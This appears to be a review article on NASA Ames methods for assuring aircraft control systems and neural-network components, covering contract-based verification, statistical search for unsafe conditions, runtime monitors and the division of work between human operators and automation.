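One of the contracts limits the force on the control surfaces. Each computer sends a signal to its own actuator, and the four actuators push on the same surface. If only *n* computers are working, each multiplies its command by 4/*n* to make up for the others. If a normal command is at most *h*, the average of the four signals is at most

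*n* × (4/*n*) × *h* / 4 = *h*,

so the average stays within its limit as computers fail. On a laptop, AGREE proved the contract of the whole system, which includes this limit, in 7 seconds and the contract of a single computer in 115 seconds.

Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. For example, two connected components might each guarantee a positive output if their input is positive. Each guarantee then depends on the other, and neither has independent support. AGREE prevents this by ordering the components. The proof for a component may use any component's guarantees from previous ticks, but within the current tick it may use only the guarantees of components earlier in the order.

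AGREE checked whether any program could satisfy the contract for every allowed input, and found a contradiction that both the engineers who wrote the requirements and those who formalised them had missed. A computer's multiplier had to be 0 if its command had failed and 1 if the computer had lost its data link to the others, so no program could comply when both happened. The engineers decided that 0 should take priority.

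AGREE also found that the design broke a requirement about what to do when two sensors disagree. The engineers concluded that the design was right and changed the requirement. Backes and colleagues reported that this happened often. The tool could show that the requirement and the design conflicted, but people still had to judge which was wrong as part of validation.

The team also had trouble with a requirement that the aircraft remain easy enough to fly after failures, as rated subjectively by pilots on the Cooper-Harper scale. They replaced it with the limit on the average signal and a rule that the number of valid signals never increases. They considered these conditions necessary, but an aircraft could meet both and still be hard to fly. In their English version of the rule, the number of failed computers decreases, which is the opposite of their formula. They also assumed that all the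 computers run on the same clock, which is not true of many systems.

### Ames's tools for learned components by 2025

In April 2025 NASA held a closing workshop for its System-Wide Safety project's work on assuring complex autonomous systems. Morris and Brat (2025) wrote in *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance* that conventional systems have an established but expensive path to certification, and that it was unclear whether systems that use AI have one. Davies managed the project in 2021, but she is not an author of the neural network studies discussed here.

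At the workshop, Brat reported in *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance* that Ames had created or updated more than ten tools. One of them, FRET, translates requirements written in restricted English into formal logic and checks them for conflicts. It had gained support for probabilistic requirements, an extension Brat had identified as necessary in 2021. SysAI uses statistics to find the conditions in which a system operates safely. SafeDNN analyses neural networks, and its users included Boeing and the FAA. The presentation gave no measured results, but researchers had published some for SafeDNN's methods.

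Their main example was TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. The network uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) had proposed assume-guarantee reasoning for such systems in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, but had not worked out how to relate a network's contract to the safety of the whole aircraft.

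Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, solved this by leaving out the network and calculating what it would have to do. They modelled the controller and the aircraft's movement, with three possible positions and three headings, so the network had nine possible outputs. The aircraft had to stay within 8 metres of the centre line and turn no more than 35 degrees from it. Their method starts by allowing the network any output at any time, then works backwards from each violation of these limits to rule out the outputs that make one unavoidable. The outputs still allowed define the weakest assumption, which is the least restrictive condition on the network's outputs that keeps the aircraft safe.

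Many of the network's wrong outputs are harmless. If the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing further right, the controller must turn it left. Three of the nine outputs lead to a left turn, so all three are acceptable, although two of them are wrong about the aircraft's position or heading. The acceptable outputs form part of the specification that a learned component normally lacks. Engineers can test the network against it wherever they know the aircraft's true position.

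The assumption had 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 positions instead of three, the model grew to 92,709 states, but the assumption had only 301. A laptop generated it in about 82 seconds. But the physics was very simple. In the three-position model, a turn from a straight heading moves the aircraft exactly one position to the side.

The proof is also incomplete, because it shows that the aircraft is safe if the network satisfies the assumption, but not that the network does satisfy it. The researchers considered it infeasible to prove this because nobody can model the camera, the light and the weather precisely enough. They proposed checking the assumption in operation with a runtime monitor. Brat's team had proved all four component properties for G-120, but here the learned component's property was the one left unproved.

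Much the same group also measured how often TaxiNet was wrong. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) ran it on 11,108 images from Boeing. They sorted its outputs into five positions and three headings, and TaxiNet got the position right in 62% of images and the heading right in 70%. They then replaced the camera and network with these error rates and calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway. A check on the network's internal activity improved the results. Of the images, 82% passed the check, and the network got the heading right in 76% of those.

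The calculation assumes that the images represent the conditions the aircraft will meet and that those conditions do not change. It also treats each error as independent of the others, although a shadow across the taxiway could cause errors in many successive frames. The researchers tried to calculate confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but couldn't get beyond four steps of the aircraft's movement within two hours.

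The internal check came from a method that Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025) later released as an automated tool called Prophecy. The tool runs a network on many inputs, records its neurons' activity, and looks for patterns that always accompany a particular answer. A separate solver then tries to prove that the pattern guarantees that answer for every input within a range around the examples.

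In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the solver took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 at the last layer, where there is almost nothing left to compute. For a rule about the digit 2, one layer earlier, the process took 20 minutes. The solver ruled out confusion with six other digits and ran out of time on the remaining three. The researchers also tried Prophecy, without formal proof, on CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions. One rule meant to flag CLIP's mistakes caught about 8% of them in new images, and only 36% of the images it flagged were mistakes.

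## Simulation, human operators and monitoring in flight

Engineers have traditionally validated flight controls by testing them. In *Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation*, He, Lee and Davies consider testing sufficient for simple systems, where behaviour is roughly linear and a person handles unusual conditions. In a linear system the response grows in proportion to the input, so engineers can test a few cases and interpolate. Adaptive controllers whose neural networks keep learning during flight don't fit this description, so two tests may both end safely while a case between them ends in a crash. Such systems are also often too large for formal proof. Davies and her colleagues therefore used statistics to decide which cases to simulate.

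### Searching for the edge of the safe region

In the review of NASA's programme, Brat describes how engineers use the Ames tool MARGInS. They start with test cases spread across the range of possible inputs, run the simulation on each, and label the results safe or unsafe. The tool then estimates the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs and how uncertain that estimate is. If the uncertainty is too large, the tool picks new cases near the inputs already known to be dangerous, and the process repeats.

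Suppose a run is unsafe if an aircraft strays more than 40 feet from the centre line of a runway. For one untried case, the statistical model predicts a deviation of 38 feet, with a standard deviation of 5 feet. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 34%, so the run is well worth doing. For another case, the model predicts 10 feet with the same standard deviation. The chance is then about one in a billion, so the run would add almost no information.

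Brat did not want to eliminate testing, partly because pilots and controllers are more comfortable with a system that has been tested. The review gives no figures for how many runs MARGInS saves.

*MARGInS* (Davies, Pressburger and colleagues, 2014) describes how the tool of that name was used on a test of the launch abort system for Orion, NASA's crewed spacecraft. Covering everything the vehicle might do, not only its ideal flight, took 10,000 to 100,000 simulated runs with hundreds of variables. The tool sorted the runs into risk classes and helped the engineers trace an unexplained thrust instability to a mixture of real physics and errors in the model.

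They also combined the tool with a model checker to find an error that neither method could have found alone. A simulation of an adaptive flight controller occasionally produced "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as 0/0. The model checker ran out of memory on its first pass through the neural networks, and with the networks removed it completed only seven passes through the control loop. Statistical testing found inputs to the whole system that eventually led to the error, but could not locate the cause. The team then had the model checker analyse only the step where the error first occurred, using the inputs that the faulty module received at that moment.

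### A conflict detector with a hidden weak spot

In *Validating an Air Traffic Management Concept of Operation using Statistical Modeling* (2013), He and Davies studied T-TSAFE, a NASA program that predicts the paths of aircraft near an airport for the next two minutes and warns when two are about to come too close. The usual minimum separation is 3 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, but the rules near airports are more complicated. The researchers treated the program as a black box, changing its inputs and recording its outputs. All their tests used one pair of descending aircraft from a real incident.

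He and Davies first varied 14 settings. Ten were numbers, which they changed by up to 25% in five steps, and four were choices between algorithms. Trying every combination would have taken about 352 million runs, so they used 2,467, chosen to cover the combinations of any three settings. Only three settings had much effect: the minimum horizontal separation, how often the program checks for conflicts, and the algorithm that detects them. The effect of the first is obvious, since it defines a conflict. The choice of algorithm for predicting the aircraft's paths made surprisingly little difference, though they suspected that more varied flights might change that result.

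They then added a constant error of up to 1,000 feet to each aircraft's altitude. The predicted time until the aircraft came too close stayed normal for almost all combinations of errors. It dropped to an unacceptable value in a small triangular region of combinations, where one altitude was roughly 250 to 375 feet too low and the other 25 to 150 feet too high.

The triangle fits in a square 125 feet on a side, in a range of 2,000 by 2,000 feet. A random test has a chance of (125/2,000)² = 1/256 of landing in the square, so 100 random tests would all miss it about two-thirds of the time. With five inputs instead of two, and a region equally narrow in each, the chance for a single test would fall to about one in a million. This is why it helps to concentrate tests on the boundary. But at least one test has to land in the region, or find some sign of it nearby, before the search can concentrate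 there.

The related paper *Bayesian Statistics and Uncertainty Quantification for Safety Boundary Analysis in Complex Systems* represents boundaries as simple shapes, such as triangles, and estimates their dimensions from a few runs. Engineers can understand these shapes much more easily than a list of several thousand points.

With Joseph Krall and Tim Menzies, Davies also developed GALE, a search method for finding designs that balance competing goals. GALE repeatedly divides the candidate designs in half and simulates only the two most different candidates at each split. For 1,024 candidates, it needs at most 20 simulations per round (2 × log₂ 1,024). The method relies on similar designs performing similarly, and a weak spot as small as the one in T-TSAFE could easily lie between the candidates it simulates. The three also used simulated pilots to look for ways to reduce problems during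 landing.

### A neural network that fails in the afternoon

*Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu, Brat and Davies, applied the same kind of search to a learned component. The system did much the same job as TaxiNet, using a camera on the wing to steer an aircraft along the centre line of a runway. The team used the Ames tool SysAI to choose the cases and ran the system in the commercial flight simulator X-Plane. Each run of the camera experiments had 1,500 successive images.

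The network had been trained on images from 9 a.m. In clear weather, it usually kept the aircraft within 40 feet of the centre line from then until about 1 p.m. After that the success rate dropped sharply, because part of the wing cast a shadow on the runway. Wrong brightness or contrast settings also made the aircraft leave the runway, usually to the left. The team then simulated dirt on the lens with a black square ten pixels wide. The square made little difference in most parts of the image, but it badly degraded the steering when it was near the horizon or the front wheel.

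A simulation can show only the effects it models. The team found the afternoon failure because X-Plane draws the wing's shadow. In a simulator without shadows, the same network might have passed at every hour of the day. A black square is a crude substitute for a raindrop, which bends light as well as blocking it. Because the network's training images came from the same simulator, engineers can't use the success rates to judge how well it would work with a real camera.

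### Dividing the work between people and machines

If engineers can't find every dangerous condition in advance, a person or a system has to deal with the rest in flight. Davies told Fierce Electronics in 2020 that "people are not great monitors" because they become bored and distracted. NASA cites Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, which crashed in 2009. Its altimeters disagreed, and the pilots, who had to attend to several warnings at once, did not notice the aircraft was losing speed.

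Davies divided the work of flying into an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop keeps the aircraft stable, and she thought automation often did this better than people, especially after a control surface fails. The outer loop covers decisions about where to go and what to do when something goes wrong. She expected people to keep making those decisions, with more advice from machines, because machines miss subtle changes in a situation.

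Davies's example of Flight 1549, the 2009 landing on the Hudson River, fits both halves of this division. The crew quickly decided that they could not reach either of two nearby airports. In later simulations, the odds of landing successfully at either one were lower than Davies and her colleagues would have liked, so she thought the decision was probably right. But the crew missed a few items on the shortened checklist, and she considered automation very good at checklists.

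The same division could let fewer people handle more aircraft. Davies said that large unmanned aircraft often needed three operators each, while people in the field were talking about one operator for as many as three aircraft. She suggested that three operators with nine aircraft might specialise, with one handling normal flight, one take-offs and landings, and one only problems.

Whether that works depends on how often problems coincide. Suppose each aircraft needs troubleshooting 5% of the time, independently of the others. Two or more of the nine would need it at once about 7% of the time. An operator with three aircraft would face this about 0.7% of the time, but would also have to keep flying the other two while troubleshooting one. Independence is an optimistic assumption in both cases, because a storm or a failed radio link can affect every aircraft in the area.

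Participants at the 2016 workshop called human-machine teaming the largest barrier to certification standards. One reason is probably that regulators certify equipment and license people separately, so neither approval covers how a person and a machine work together when they share a decision. In 2026 NASA and Wisk, a company developing air taxis with no pilot on board, simulated one operator supervising three aircraft. Davies had described that ratio in 2020 as something people were talking about. Such a simulation can expose confusing displays and excessive workload, but only in the emergencies that the researchers include.

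### One drone flight under the in-time safety system

The in-time aviation safety management system is NASA's proposed network of services that monitor, assess and reduce risk soon enough to prevent an accident. Davies said her project was based around building it. Koelling and colleagues gave two reasons for it in 2019. First, aviation reached its present level of safety through forensic analysis of past events, but a single accident could destroy a new industry. Second, as flights become more numerous and varied, people who have to check every risk will become a bottleneck.

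By then NASA had prototypes of three services for small drones, which dealt with battery charge, distance from other aircraft, and the risk to people on the ground. Before a drone carries blood samples across a city to a hospital, for example, the services check the planned route against the battery, the expected traffic and the number of people below. During the flight they monitor the drone's charge, its position and the wind.

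Halfway there, the drone meets a headwind. The battery service now predicts that it will arrive with 20% of its charge, and the operator requires at least 10%. If the prediction has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the chance of falling below 10% is about 0.6%, and the drone can probably continue. If the standard deviation is 8 points, the chance is about 11%. The predicted charge is the same in both cases, so the assessment has to include the uncertainty. Koelling and colleagues warned that predictions can mislead users who don't understand these limits.

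To reduce the risk, the system can alert the operator or act by itself, for example by sending the drone to a closer landing site. The other two services would rule out a site in a crowded park or a path too close to another drone. Afterwards, analysts can look for trends in the flight's data.

Automatic action requires reliable warnings. In early NASA results, algorithms that search airline data for signs of danger detected 11 safety events and raised 35 false alarms, according to Brat, Ellis and Brandt in *AI/ML Assurance*, so only 24% of the warnings were correct. That may be good enough for analysts deciding which flights to examine, particularly as existing methods don't regularly detect one of the events. But if a drone diverted at every such warning, about three in four diversions would be unnecessary, and each would carry its own risks.

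### Putting limits on a component nobody trusts

In 2024 Brat, Ellis and Brandt also set out NASA's plan for systems that contain untrusted learned components. Engineers would first study what the component does, then enforce safe limits with rigorously assured runtime monitors, which are simple components that watch a system in operation and intervene near a limit. Finally, they would build a safety argument for the whole system, covering the mission, the surroundings, the component, the monitors and the failover plans, which specify what happens when a monitor intervenes.

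Take a drone that must stay inside a fixed boundary. A neural network steers it, and a simple backup controller can bring it to a stop. The monitor repeatedly calculates the distance the backup would need:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

Here *v* is the speed towards the boundary, *t* is the delay before braking begins, and *a* is the deceleration. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 1 second and a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, *d* is 52.5 metres. The monitor switches to the backup when the boundary is that close. The switch doesn't depend on why the network was flying towards the boundary, so engineers can show that the drone stays inside without proving anything about the network.

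Simulation can help set such limits. He and colleagues suggested that the shapes their tool finds could define the operating bounds in ASTM F3269, an industry standard for runtime assurance. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, combined the analysis of the centre-line system with a runtime monitor.

### Who assures the monitor

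The boundary monitor needs only a few lines of code, so conventional testing and formal proof suit it well. Its assumptions about the drone are harder to assure. If a heavy load reduced the deceleration to 2 metres per second squared, the drone would need about 71 metres to stop, and the monitor would act almost 19 metres too late even though the software still matched its specification.

A monitor also needs trustworthy measurements. Satellite navigation can measure a drone's distance from a boundary. But a monitor that checks a camera-based steering network needs a second source of position, and an aircraft with a sufficiently accurate one needs the network less. Alternatively, the monitor can look for suspicious activity inside the network. That helped with TaxiNet, but many wrong headings still passed the check.

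The in-time safety system is a much larger problem because it has to combine many sources of data and predict what will happen. Koelling and colleagues expected that it would "almost certainly be autonomous and complex", so the argument that a monitor is safe because it is simple does not apply. NASA would have to assure the safety system with the same unfinished methods as the aircraft it protects.

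### Whether there is a safe state to go to

An air taxi full of passengers has fewer choices in an emergency than a small drone, which can often hover or land in a field. Avoiding one danger can also lead the air taxi into another. *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management* (2024) illustrates this with simulations in which software that had learned by trial and error rerouted air taxis around hazards. With one version of the software, only 0.07% of the aircraft were exposed to a risk of losing control, but more of them ran out of energy because of the detours. Training rewarded the software for good outcomes, and the researchers had to tune those rewards carefully each time they added a goal.

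A monitor that enforces a single limit would have the same difficulty. One that kept aircraft out of bad weather could send them on detours too long for their batteries. With several monitors, designers have to rank the limits in advance, and the right ranking may depend on the situation.

### Whether people can take over in time

NASA planned to study remote operation as a backup, with a person on the ground taking over when the automation reaches its limits. In the boundary example, if that person needs 10 seconds to understand the situation and begin braking, the stopping distance rises from 52.5 to 187.5 metres. Some warnings in NASA's airline data would leave little time for such a delay, including one that came 14 seconds before an unstable approach exceeded a limit.

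Someone also has to notice that a handover is needed. According to Davies, people monitor poorly and machines miss subtle changes, so in some emergencies the operator may not be watching and the machine may not alert them. Even a prompt handover can go badly. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in turbulence with unreliable airspeed readings, and one of them overcorrected. The aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

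Designers can reduce the time pressure by having the backup controller stabilise the aircraft first and asking the operator only what to do next. This matches Davies's division between the inner and outer loops, but it works only if the aircraft can stay stable while the operator decides. A drone can hover until its battery runs low. Flight 1549 could not stay in the air without engine power, and its crew had about three and a half minutes between hitting the birds and landing on the river.
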